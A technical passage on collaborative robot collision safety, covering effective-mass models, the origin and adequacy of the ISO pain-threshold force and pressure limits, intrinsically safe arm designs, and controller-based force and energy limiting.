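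A quick stop after contact can therefore soften a blow to a trapped hand or a chest, but not the first blow to a free hand or a head.

### How heavy an arm is at the point of contact

A door feels heavier to someone who pushes it near the hinge than to someone who pushes it at the handle. A robot arm's effective mass varies in a similar way with its posture, the point of contact and the direction of the blow. ISO/TS 15066 ignores all this and uses one value for the whole arm:

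m_R = M_total/2 + m_L

M_total is the mass of all the moving parts and m_L is the payload. The final draft of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the approximation of half the robot's mass, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

An exact formula for a rigid arm has existed since the 1990s:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ·J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ·u)

The formula describes an imaginary push on the arm and is easiest to read from right to left. The vector u is a push of one newton at the contact point, in the direction of the blow. The matrix Jᵀ converts this push into a turning force at each joint. The inertia matrix M describes how hard it is to turn the joints in the arm's present posture, and its inverse M⁻¹ converts the turning forces into accelerations of the joints. J converts these into an acceleration of the contact point, and uᵀ picks out the part in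 the direction of the push. Force divided by acceleration is mass, so dividing one newton by this acceleration gives the effective mass.

An outstretched robot arm has a small effective mass when someone pushes its tip sideways, because the arm swings easily, but a very large one when they push along its length, because the joints hardly turn.

The simple rule usually overstates the mass, so the speed limit is lower than necessary. Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for the Panda in postures throughout its workspace, with 20 directions for each posture. The rule gave 5.5 kilograms every time. The resulting speed limit was 57 per cent of the average exact limit for a free back and 90 per cent for a free hand, where the robot's mass matters less. Although the rule is cautious on average, it allows too much speed in postures where the true effective mass is above 5.5 kilograms.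 Lucci and colleagues also warn of this.

Switching to the exact formula doesn't necessarily make the arm safer. For the Panda, Kirschner and colleagues used it to calculate an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms, instead of the 5.5 given by the cruder rule. This raised the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. They then measured the forces at two positions in the workspace. At the lower speed the arm produced 289 newtons, slightly over the limit of 280, and 228. At the higher speed it produced 413 and 347. The cruder rule was more accurate because its overestimate of the mass partly made up for factors the model leaves out.

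Hoffmann's course slides, *Humanoid robots* (2024), also show that the force of a downward collision differed by 100 per cent between positions in the workspace, although the standard's calculation gave the same force for all of them. Svarny and colleagues calculated what mass would explain the measured collisions. For the UR10e at low speeds, they got up to 60 kilograms, about five times the 12.5 kilograms that the exact formula gives. They suspect that the force depends on the robot's dynamics and controller as well as its mass.

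### What the model leaves out

Kirschner and colleagues found that the model erred in both directions. The limit for a trapped hand was 280 newtons, but the four arms produced between 228 and 427 newtons at the speeds the model permitted using the standard's own rule for the robot's mass. For the back, the model mostly predicted more force than they measured, often by over 100 newtons. They concluded that engineers should measure the force of such contacts rather than calculate it.

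The model uses a single force and ignores the contact area, but a given force hurts more through an edge than through a flat surface. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for this with pressure limits, which permit a force equal to the pressure multiplied by the area. If pressure is the tighter limit, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, so a gripper with narrow fingers can need a much lower speed than the bare arm. A larger area raises the permitted speed in the same proportion, but only until the separate force limit becomes the tighter one.

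The model also treats the robot's surface as rigid. Svarny and colleagues add a term, ½·k_s·d², for the energy that padding absorbs before it is completely flat, where k_s is the padding's stiffness and d is how far it can compress. Padding that compresses by 16 millimetres with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre absorbs about 0.38 joules, about three times the 0.13 joules that a hand stores at the limit of 140 newtons. By this calculation, the padding doubles the UR10e's speed limit for a lasting squeeze, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second.

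The model treats flesh as a perfect spring and ignores damping, which is the flesh's resistance to being compressed quickly. Light damping lowers the peak force because it absorbs some of the energy. Strong damping can raise the peak force, because the resistance is greatest at the start of the blow, when the flesh is compressing fastest.

For a trapped person, the model's most serious omission is the robot's drive. The model treats the robot as a coasting block that pushes only with the energy it had at impact. A real arm has motors, and unless it detects the contact, its controller makes them push harder to stay on the programmed path. Svarny and colleagues tested this with a KUKA LBR iiwa, a collaborative arm with an effective mass of about 10 kilograms under the standard's rule. With its own collision stop switched off and no stop from the skin, the arm exceeded 500 newtons against a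 fixed target even at low speeds. The model predicts about 170 newtons at 0.2 metres per second, the slowest speed in their tests.

Slowing the arm further doesn't remove this danger. In 2009, Haddadin and colleagues analysed an arm that slowly straightens its elbow against a trapped head. As the arm approaches full stretch, its joints gain leverage, and the force it can exert grows without limit. They calculated that their 14-kilogram arm could break the upper jaw if it met the head about 27 centimetres before full stretch, however slowly it moved. In their simulation, a sensitive collision detector that made the arm reverse kept the force too low to break the bone.

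The speed limit of 0.13 metres per second for a trapped hand therefore holds only if the arm stops pushing after the blow or its motors are too weak to press with more than 140 newtons.

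## Where the limits on force and pressure come from

The 140-newton limit on how hard a robot may press on a trapped hand comes from a survey of older injury research. The pressure limits that apply alongside it come from an experiment in which researchers pressed a small plunger against a hundred people until it began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 lists both in one table, although the evidence behind them is very different.

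### The insurers' first limits

Germany's accident insurers set limits before anyone had measured people's tolerance systematically. Their research institute, BGIA (2009), divided the body into 15 regions and set limits on squeezing force, impact force and pressure for each. The numbers came from a literature survey, and BGIA told users to treat them as guide values that new research might change. Its criterion allowed slight injuries but ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and anything above the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank injuries by severity.

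Of the twelve limits on squeezing force that ISO published in 2016, nine are identical to BGIA's and the other three differ by 5 or 10 newtons. DGUV attributes these limits to a review of 180 sources and puts them below the threshold for a grade 1 injury. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute that tests robot collisions on volunteers, most of the limits in ISO's specification are provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

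### Pressing until it hurts

The insurers then paid for an experiment at the University of Mainz. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men. Forty worked in the metal industry, and most of the others were students, university staff or their acquaintances.

The researchers tested 29 points on the body, three times each. They held the body part still while a machine pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres across with rounded edges, against the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons a second, or by 2 at sensitive points such as the temple. Participants pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt, and the plunger withdrew. The researchers did not test the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts, and they left out the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

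A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure was distributed, which affects the force at which pain begins. In an early trial, a loose film wrinkled under the plunger, the participants felt the folds as sharp, and the pain began at too low a force.

The force at which people felt pain varied widely. At the chewing muscle, half the participants felt pain by 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt it by 9 newtons and the least sensitive tenth only above 26. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain by 35 and the least sensitive tenth only above 102. Women felt pain at lower forces than men at every point, and metalworkers tolerated more force than the other participants at almost every point. Age made little difference, although half the participants were under 32.

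### From pain thresholds to limits

For the same fingertip, pain began at a peak pressure of 84 newtons per square centimetre or less in the most sensitive tenth of participants, and the median threshold was 185. ISO set the limit at 270, about one and a half times the median. That limit is the third quartile of the participants' thresholds, so about three quarters of them would already feel pain at that pressure.

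The table shows the limits for six body regions. The pressure limits vary within a region because the researchers usually tested several points in it.

| Body region | Force, lasting squeeze | Force, short blow | Peak pressure, lasting squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no extra allowance | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | no extra allowance | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
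| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

The Mainz tests used only slow pressing, so the limits for short blows had to come from another source. ISO doubled both the force and the pressure limits, reasoning that tissue tolerates more when the load is brief. DGUV traces the factor to two earlier studies, which indicated a multiplier of at least two. BGIA had never allowed a blow more than 1.5 times the squeezing force. Doubling raised the permitted force of a blow to the back from BGIA's 250 newtons to 420.

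Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested blows and squeezes in a study of 112 volunteers and 28 points on the body. For blows, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the volunteer, slightly faster each time, until a blow hurt a little. The front of the pendulum carried either a foam disc or a copy of the Mainz plunger. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles in advance. For squeezes, the researchers used a hand-cranked press.

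With the foam disc, the calculated limits for a blow were 1.1 to 2.7 times those for a squeeze, depending on the point. With the plunger, they were 1.4 to 5.6 times as high. Doubling the squeeze limit to set the limit for a blow is therefore cautious at some points and too generous at others. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the standards committees have these results for their next revision.

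The doubling does not apply to the head. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot hit anyone's head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. If designers cannot rule out such contact, they must make it as unlikely as possible and measure it against the limits. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. If designers cannot prevent trapping altogether, it should affect only the arms and hands.

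### Why pain and not injury

Pain is an odd basis for a safety limit because nobody can check what another person feels. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes pain as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning, and notes that it varies from person to person and day to day. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) classes contacts at the pain threshold as unpleasant rather than as injuries.

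Pain was also a more practical basis for the limits than injury. Behrens and colleagues found little usable data on slight injuries, because experiments on corpses and animals typically use loads heavy enough to kill. Volunteers can provide data on pain without being harmed, since they stop the test as soon as it hurts, but an experiment on bruising has to bruise them.

The Mainz results mostly support the idea that pain comes before injury. The researchers found 16 small bruises on ten people in 12,047 measurements. None appeared after the first pressing of a point. Behrens and colleagues found no injuries. From earlier experiments on volunteers, they estimate that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. This estimate is uncertain because only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in more than one volunteer.

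### Are the limits too strict?

If people bruise only at three times the load that hurts, a pain limit makes robots slower than injury prevention requires. Demaitre's *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (2016) reports that researchers at Fraunhofer IFF were already making this objection when ISO published its limits. Behrens and colleagues also expect pain limits to produce slow robots, and they want the field to discuss whether to allow slight injuries.

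Tripling the limit for a trapped hand would raise the UR10e's speed from 0.13 to about 0.4 metres per second, but the real margin before injury is probably much smaller than a factor of three. The larger margin depends on the present limits lying at the onset of pain, and they don't. The force limit for the hand comes from injury research, and the pressure limits are higher than most people's pain thresholds.

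### Are they too lax?

Some of the pressure limits may be too high even for healthy adults. The film on the Mainz plunger had no sensors at the corners, where the pressure was often highest, so the researchers estimated the corner values from neighbouring readings. Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on eleven of their volunteers with the same type of plunger and film. For the least sensitive tenth of people, the Mainz values averaged almost three times theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz figures combined a peak pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre with a force of only 36 newtons, about a tenth of the force Behrens and colleagues would expect.

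Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, and Behrens and colleagues had to estimate the corner pressures too. But Park and colleagues tested 90 men with the same kind of plunger, and their values were also much closer to the newer ones. If the Mainz peaks are too high, a robot could pass a pressure test while pressing harder than ISO intended.

Engineers can add to this error by calculating the pressure instead of measuring it. The median force at the chewing muscle was 15 newtons, which averages only about 8 newtons per square centimetre over the plunger, while the median peak pressure was 66. An engineer who treated the face's pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre as an average over the same area would calculate an allowable force of about 210 newtons. The separate force limit would still cap the contact at 65 newtons, but nine in ten participants had felt pain by 26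 newtons.

The limits also offer little guidance for children or frail people. Muttray and colleagues excluded pregnant women and people with clotting disorders, osteoporosis, diabetes or chronic pain, as well as anyone taking painkillers or blood thinners. Pain may be a poor warning for some of these people: someone on blood thinners may bruise under a force that hardly hurts, and someone with nerve damage may feel nothing until the injury has begun. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results cannot be applied directly to people who are ill. Later experiments have not filled this gap. Behrens and colleagues also accepted only healthy people of working age, and *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* covers 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

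The insurers address this by controlling who works with the robot. BGIA required these workers to be healthy and left the decision to the company doctor. This is reasonable for a factory, which can examine its workers and keep visitors out. It does not help in a home or a hospital, where the people near a robot may include a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones. Using the factory limits in such places would require new evidence.

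Pain thresholds also vary too widely among healthy adults for a single limit to suit everyone. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the pressure at which pain began at one body point ranged from 7 newtons per square centimetre at the 5th percentile to 104 at the 95th.

A committee can choose a lower percentile, but the robot then has to move more slowly. If ISO had set the fingertip pressure limit to protect nine in ten of the Mainz participants from pain, it would be 84 instead of 270, and the permitted speed would fall by more than two thirds wherever pressure is the tighter limit. Behrens and colleagues give a formula for the limit at any percentile and for any mix of men and women. Their proposal keeps the 75th percentile and assumes that 70 per cent of workers are men, so its limits would be too high for a mostly female workforce at the points on the body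 where women are more sensitive.

### Repeated contact and other machines

Repeated contact is also a concern, because the bruises in the Mainz tests appeared only from the second round of pressing. Muttray and colleagues reply that a robot should not trap the same body part twice in quick succession, because trapping is unwanted and the company has to find its cause. Their argument doesn't cover a robot that brushes against the same worker many times a shift.

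ISO's draft of ISO/TR 21260, a technical report on contact with moving parts of machinery in general, sets limits according to how often contact can happen. It places the limits for contacts that may happen any number of times below the threshold of pain. Higher limits apply to contacts that can happen to the same person at most once a day, and these contacts may cause slight bruising.

| Type of contact | Any number of times | At most once a day |
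|---|---|---|
| Short impact | 44 N and 56 N/cm² | 120 N and 150 N/cm² |
| Lasting squeeze | 22 N and 28 N/cm² | 43 N and 54 N/cm² |

The draft also limits impact energy to 0.18 joules per square centimetre for frequent contacts and 1 joule for rare ones. The same limits apply to the whole body up to the shoulders, and designers have to prevent any contact above the shoulders.

The draft's force limits are not directly comparable with those for robots, although they look far stricter. Each force limit is almost exactly the pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 square centimetres, the smallest contact area the draft considers, so the force limits seem to apply to very small contacts. The draft's pressure limits are also lower than the robot limits, which allow at least 120 newtons per square centimetre for a lasting squeeze anywhere below the neck, although the robot limits are peak values and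 the draft's appear to be averages.

The draft focuses on adults, so it does not settle the question of children either. Voting on it closed in September 2025, and in October ISO referred it back to the committee instead of publishing it.

### What made the limits possible

For all these faults, researchers could measure what people tolerate without knowing anything about the robot. The same push hurts just as much whether it comes from a programming error, a broken sensor or a robot working as intended. One table can therefore apply even to robots designed after the volunteers took part.

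It also helped that this kind of harm has a mild early stage that people can report. The Mainz researchers repeated the measurements on 40 participants, usually a week later and, for half of them, with a different examiner. The results agreed well, and most of the variation came from differences between people rather than from the method. At the fingertip, the least sensitive tenth of participants tolerated about three times as much force as the most sensitive tenth. Because the range is known, a committee can choose a point in it and know roughly how many healthy adults will feel pain at the limit.

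The method cannot produce limits for body parts that are unsafe to test on volunteers. Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage vital nerves. The researchers instead estimated the neck muscle's limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2. ISO's table has no limits for the eyes or the larynx.

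## Building a robot that cannot push or strike hard

Once the limits on force and pressure are known, a designer can build a robot that can't exceed them, whatever its software commands. The peak force of a blow is F = v·√(k·μ), so the designer can reduce it by lowering the robot's effective mass, softening the contact or capping the speed. The force of a lasting squeeze depends instead on the greatest force the motors can sustain. Designers also have to account for stored energy, because a spring or a tank of compressed air can move an arm after the power is off.

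### Light links, weak motors and clutches

Lighter links reduce the effective mass. Each motor has to carry everything beyond it, so a lighter forearm allows a smaller elbow motor, which allows a lighter upper arm. But making the arm lighter also makes it less precise. Zinn, Khatib and colleagues (2002), in *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*, point out that light arms have flexible drive trains, which limit how quickly the controller can correct a movement.

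The position of the mass matters too. A 1-kilogram motor at the wrist, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, adds a kilogram to the effective mass when the arm swings sideways into someone, but the same motor mounted 5 centimetres from the shoulder adds only about 7 grams. The arm in *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) has as many motors as possible in the robot's body and drives the elbow through a linkage. The wrist motors have to stay on the arm, so they are lighter and weaker. Other robots transmit force through cables, also called tendons, but cables stretch, and a distant motor cannot control movements faster than the cable's own vibration.

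A robot that cannot push hard needs weak motors or a power supply that cannot deliver more than a certain current, because a motor's torque (turning force) is roughly proportional to its current. Moving a motor to a different place on the robot doesn't reduce how hard it can push. A current limit set in software doesn't count as a limit by construction. Lens (2012) recommends low-power motors for service robots because sensors, hardware and software can all fail.

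Limiting a joint's torque does not fully limit its force, however, because the force also depends on the distance from the joint. A joint that can exert 25 newton-metres pushes with 50 newtons at half a metre, but with 250 newtons at 10 centimetres. An arm close to full stretch can also press much harder than would be expected from its torques, as in the earlier example of the trapped head.

A slip clutch between the motor and the link also limits torque. It slips above a set torque, which disconnects the motor's inertia from the blow. In their crash tests, Haddadin and colleagues tested a similar device, a tool flange that breaks away above a set force. They mounted it on a 54-kilogram industrial robot with an effective mass of about 12 kilograms, but only the flange and the striking tool, 1.4 kilograms together, took part in the impact. The head-injury scores were lower than for the 14-kilogram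 arm designed to work with people. However, the flange doesn't protect someone hit by the robot's elbow, and a robot whose clutch has slipped may drop its load or no longer measure its position correctly.

### Why gears make an arm heavier

Electric motors produce little torque for their weight, so most robots use gears. A 100:1 gear turns the joint once for every 100 turns of the motor and multiplies the torque by 100, ignoring friction. It also makes the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, much harder to move from outside. Someone who pushes the arm has to spin the rotor 100 times as fast as the joint turns, and the gear multiplies the rotor's resistance by another 100. The rotor's inertia at the joint therefore grows with the square of the gear ratio N:

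I_joint = N² · I_rotor

A ring-shaped rotor 5 centimetres across that weighs 160 grams has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². Behind a 100:1 gear, it acts as 1 kg·m² at the joint. Dividing by the square of the distance from the joint gives the equivalent mass, which is 4 kilograms at half a metre (1/0.5²). Behind a 10:1 gear, the same rotor acts as only 0.04 kilograms at that distance. ISO's rule of half the moving mass plus the payload has no term for gearing, so this rotor adds 80 grams in both cases.

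The low gear also delivers only a tenth of the torque. The table compares two ways of recovering the lost torque, assuming that the original motor produces 1 newton-metre.

| Motor and gear | Torque at the joint | Inertia at the joint | Equivalent mass at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rotor, 100:1 | 100 N·m | 1 kg·m² | 4 kg |
| Original rotor, 10:1 | 10 N·m | 0.01 kg·m² | 0.04 kg |
| Rotor ten times as wide, same mass, 10:1 | 100 N·m | 1 kg·m² | 4 kg |
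| Ten original rotors on one shaft, 10:1 | 100 N·m | 0.1 kg·m² | 0.4 kg |

In theory, widening the rotor does not make an arm easier to push. For a thin ring of constant mass, torque grows in proportion to the width, which allows a lower gear ratio, but inertia grows with the square of the width and exactly cancels the benefit. *AthenaZero* (2026), on a two-armed robot with low inertia, cites this scaling law but adds that it is idealised. Real gears add mass, inertia and friction, so in practice large motors with little or no gearing do make an arm easier to push. Adding motor mass, as in the last row, also works, but the motor then weighs ten times as much and has to sit near the body.

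Low gearing also makes contact easier to detect. A push on the arm turns the motor, and the controller can estimate the force from the motor current without a torque sensor in each joint.

But a low gear ratio removes a built-in limit on speed. If the motor can turn at 3,000 revolutions per minute, a point half a metre from the joint can move no faster than 1.6 metres per second with the 100:1 gear. With the 10:1 gear, it could reach 16 metres per second, given enough room to accelerate. The designer then has to cap the speed another way, such as by lowering the supply voltage, or rely on software to limit it.

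### Springs in the joints and padding

A spring between the gear and the link lets the link give way before the motor's inertia reaches the person. Haddadin and colleagues simulated blows to the head with three joint stiffnesses and got practically the same contact force each time, though some robot designers had expected springs to make collisions much milder. The gears and torque sensors of the researchers' lightweight arm were already flexible enough to keep the motors' inertia from adding to such a short impact. Softer joints might still help in longer contacts with softer parts of the body, or on heavy industrial robots with very stiff joints.

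Springs in the joints can even make a robot more dangerous. They can store energy and then release it, moving the link faster than the motor could. Since speed matters most in a hard impact, Haddadin and colleagues concluded that a springy joint may be worse than a stiff one when the robot moves as fast as it can. Springs also make the arm less precise, because it sags and sways under load.

Padding lowers the contact stiffness and spreads the force over a larger area, but the softest padding is not always the best. The pad in the earlier example, with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre and 16 millimetres of travel, is fully compressed at 48 newtons, well below the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand. A pad with the same travel but nearly three times the stiffness would be fully compressed only at 140 newtons, and would absorb 1.1 joules instead of 0.38.

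Padding can't reduce a lasting push, because the motors flatten it and keep pressing. Svarny and colleagues found that a UR10e with a padded skin that triggered an emergency stop on contact could safely hit a fixed target at up to 0.45 metres per second, compared with the 0.13 metres per second that ISO's formula allows for a trapped hand. The higher speed depends on a sensor and a stop, so it doesn't come from a limit built into the robot.

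### More strength without as much hazard

A robot arm uses much of its strength to hold itself up. Suppose an arm weighs 5 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.3 metres from the shoulder, and has to hold a 2-kilogram load 0.6 metres from the shoulder. When the arm is horizontal, the shoulder motor needs 26.5 newton-metres of torque, 14.7 to support the arm and 11.8 to support the load.

The motor can still produce all of that torque when the arm carries no load. If the motor drives the arm downwards, the arm's weight adds to the push, and the hand presses with (26.5 + 14.7)/0.6, or about 69 newtons, even though the arm can lift a load of only 20 newtons.

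If a spring carries the arm's own weight, as in many desk lamps, the motor needs only 11.8 newton-metres to lift the same load. The hand then can't press with more than 20 newtons in either direction, which is less than a third of its maximum without the spring.

The drawback of this spring is that it stores about 15 joules as the arm swings down from upright to horizontal, while the flesh of a trapped hand stores only 0.13 joules at its limit. If a mechanic removes the forearm without locking the spring, the spring can throw the rest of the arm upwards. A counterweight avoids this but adds mass. Balancing the same arm would take 10 kilograms placed 15 centimetres behind the shoulder, which would add about 0.6 kilograms to the effective mass at the hand.

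Zinn and colleagues found another way to separate strength from inertia. Most of the large forces a robot needs, such as those that hold up a load or carry it along a path, change slowly. The fast forces, which correct small disturbances, are much weaker. They therefore gave each joint two motors. A large one at the base supplies the slow forces through cables and a spring. The spring isolates most of the large motor's inertia from anyone the arm hits. A small motor at the joint supplies the fast forces and needs little gearing.

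In a two-joint prototype, this reduced the effective inertia almost tenfold. The arm could follow movements of up to about 5 cycles per second, compared with 2 for the base motors alone, and its position errors fell about tenfold. The benefit should be larger for robots that carry more, because a conventional arm needs bigger geared motors for heavier loads. Haddadin and colleagues later found that a 2004 paper by the same group had used the wrong unit for acceleration in its head-injury estimates. The error exaggerated the danger of conventional arms but doesn't affect the reduction in inertia.

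This design protects people from blows better than from squeezes. Given time, the base motor can wind up the spring and press on a trapped hand as hard as any equally strong motor. The design also needs twice as many motors, plus cables and springs, so Zinn and colleagues suggest using it only for the inner joints and fitting ordinary small motors at the wrist.

Later versions replaced the large electric motor with artificial muscles driven by compressed air. *Design and Control of a Bio-inspired Human-friendly Robot* (Shin, Sardellitti and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that combines these muscles with small electric motors and hollow plastic links. Stanford University's *Human Friendly Robot Design* again reports a tenfold reduction in effective inertia, with added complexity. Air muscles are naturally soft, but Zinn and colleagues had warned in 2002 that compressed air stores a lot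 of energy and responds too slowly to be easily controlled.

### Robots weak enough to need less protection

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides industrial robots into two classes and sets lighter safety requirements for the weaker one, Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions for Class I. The arm's moving parts can have a mass of at most 10 kilograms, its force can be at most 50 newtons, and its tool point can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Every other industrial robot is Class II. The limits apply to what the arm could do without its safety functions, so a strong arm whose software keeps it to 50 newtons is still Class II. If the base moves during use, its mass counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II. The arm in the spring example would fail the force test without its balancing spring, at 69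 newtons, but pass with it, at 20.

In return, the safety functions of a Class I robot are allowed to be less reliable. Engineers grade this reliability from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Class II robots generally need level d, and one way to comply involves keeping dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. Class I robots need only level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A single circuit that doesn't check itself for faults can reach that level. The lower reliability is acceptable because the arm is still weak and slow when a safety function fails.

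Class I is intended for "very weak robots", and the vast majority of robots are expected to be Class II, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee. In *Changes to ISO 10218*, a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, Taczała (2025) sees uses for Class I robots in handling test tubes, assembling electronics and packing cosmetics, but not in many car, metal or furniture factories.

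Even these thresholds don't guarantee painless contact. A force of 50 newtons is below ISO's force limits, but most participants in the Mainz study felt pain at the chewing muscle well before the force reached that level. Ferraro and colleagues nonetheless write that 50 newtons is below the study's pain limits for every part of the body.

The 50-newton threshold also seems to cover only a lasting squeeze. Ferraro and colleagues read it that way because the standard doesn't clearly define the clamping force in its test. Under ISO's collision model, the heaviest Class I arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms without a payload, and at full speed it would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of about 150 newtons, well within the 280 newtons allowed for a short blow. A trapped face is about as stiff as a hand, so the same blow would exert more than twice the 65 newtons allowed there.

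### What a built-in limit survives

A limit built into a robot's mechanics holds against anything that acts only through the robot's commands, including a programming error, an intruder who takes over the controller, or a bad policy (a learned program that chooses the robot's movements). If an arm can push with at most 50 newtons, none of these can make it push with 500. Zinn and colleagues gave the same reason for starting with the mechanics, noting that even a robust system can behave unpredictably after an electrical, sensor or software fault. The limit holds even if nobody foresaw the fault. An intruder can still use the arm's full strength, though, and press on the same person repeatedly.

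The limit is much less secure against physical changes. Zanella and colleagues point out that a new tool or a sharp workpiece can concentrate the same push on a smaller area. A 50-newton push spread over half a square centimetre gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, just under ISO's lowest limit. The same push through a screwdriver tip a tenth of that size gives 1,000 newtons per square centimetre.

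The lighter requirements for Class I may then be inadequate. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a dangerous tool can require safety functions above level b. If stopping the tool safely also depends on the arm's level-b stop, a better stop on the tool doesn't raise the safety level of the combined system. The installer has to add an independent safety function or improve the arm's stop.

A payload can make an arm hit harder even if the motors stay the same. ISO counts only the arm's moving parts towards the 10 kilograms and defines the tool and workpiece separately as payload. Under ISO's rule, adding a 2-kilogram payload to a 6-kilogram arm raises its effective mass from 3 to 5 kilograms. At the same speed, the arm then hits a trapped hand nearly a third harder.

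Weak motors also don't reduce how hard a falling object hits. A 2-kilogram part that slips from a gripper a metre above someone's foot lands with about 20 joules of energy, more than 60 times that of a 10-kilogram arm moving at the Class I speed limit. A robot that falls over lands with its whole weight, however weak its motors are.

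## Holding the limit by control, including over learned behaviour

An arm that can lift 10 kilograms can push with about 100 newtons, twice the force that Class I allows. Most industrial robots are too strong, heavy or fast for that class, so they depend on sensors and software to keep contact within the limits.

### Monitoring, detecting and stopping

A collaborative arm typically has safety functions that work separately from the software that plans its movements. They compare the position and speed of the joints and tool, and the estimated contact force, with limits the installer has set. Duplicate sensors and circuits help ensure that a single fault stops the robot instead of disabling the check. The speed limit keeps the force of the first impact within ISO's limits, and the force limit matters once the arm has touched something. A position limit can keep the arm below head height, or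 away from a wall where it might trap someone.

Few arms have sensors in their skin, so most estimate contact from the torques in their joints. The equation of motion for an arm is

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + G(q) = τ + τ_ext

The left side is the torque that the arm's movement requires. It depends on the joints' positions q, speeds q̇ and accelerations q̈, through the arm's inertia (M), the forces that moving joints exert on each other (C) and gravity (G). On the right, τ is the torque from the motors, which the robot measures with torque sensors or estimates from the motor current, and τ_ext is the torque from outside contact with the arm. The controller calculates the left side from a model of the arm and subtracts τ. If the remainder exceeds a threshold, the controller treats it as a collision and triggers a protective stop.

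The threshold has to allow for friction and errors in the model, or the robot will stop when nothing has touched it. It also has to be lower than the force the person can tolerate, because the force keeps rising until the robot reacts. If an arm moves at 0.1 metres per second and takes 10 milliseconds to react, it presses another millimetre into a trapped hand. The hand's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, so the force rises from a threshold of 100 newtons to 175 newtons.

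Force limiting of this kind still relies on a stop, but the person's safety depends on it less than under speed and separation monitoring. If the stop fails on a UR10e that has already slowed to 0.13 metres per second, the first impact on a trapped hand is still within the limit, and the danger is that the robot keeps pushing.

### Energy budgets

A protective stop interrupts the work, and an arm that locks in place can keep squeezing whatever it has trapped. A controller can instead limit the robot's energy continuously, so that the arm gives way on contact and continues working afterwards.

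Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021), in *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, argue for limiting the robot's energy because the usual safety measures, such as monitoring speed or predicting contact force, depend on the coordinates an engineer chooses. Nobody can foresee every contact in an unstructured environment. The energy of the whole arm is the same in any coordinates, so one energy value can replace several separate safety settings.

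Their method applies to impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to a moving target. A summary on Lachner's website, *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction* (2022), describes how energy is transferred during contact. The virtual spring stores potential energy, which becomes kinetic energy as the arm starts to move. In a collision, the kinetic energy goes into the person's flesh. If the arm has trapped someone, it hardly moves and has almost no kinetic energy, but the target keeps moving and stretches the virtual spring, so the force keeps growing.

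If a robot arm is controlled as though a virtual spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre were pulling it to its target, an arm stuck 10 centimetres short pushes with 100 newtons, and the spring stores 5 joules. To limit the stored energy to 0.5 joules, the controller would have to reduce the stiffness to 100 newtons per metre, and the push would fall to 10 newtons. Lachner and colleagues' controller adjusts its settings in this way to limit the kinetic energy in a collision and the potential energy when someone is trapped.

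Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, start softening the arm before it reaches its budget. A PD controller, the most common kind, pulls each joint towards its target with a virtual spring and slows it with virtual damping. Saqib and colleagues scale the strength of both by a factor

r = 1 / (1 + (L/β)^α)

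Here L is the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the virtual springs, β is the energy around which the arm starts to soften, and α determines how abruptly it softens. In the simulations, β was 1 joule, α was 10 and the limit was 1.5 joules. At 0.5 joules, r is 0.999 and the arm behaves normally. r falls to 0.5 at 1 joule and 0.03 at 1.4 joules. A separate term adds damping when the kinetic energy is high, so that the softened arm doesn't move too fast when a person pushes it.

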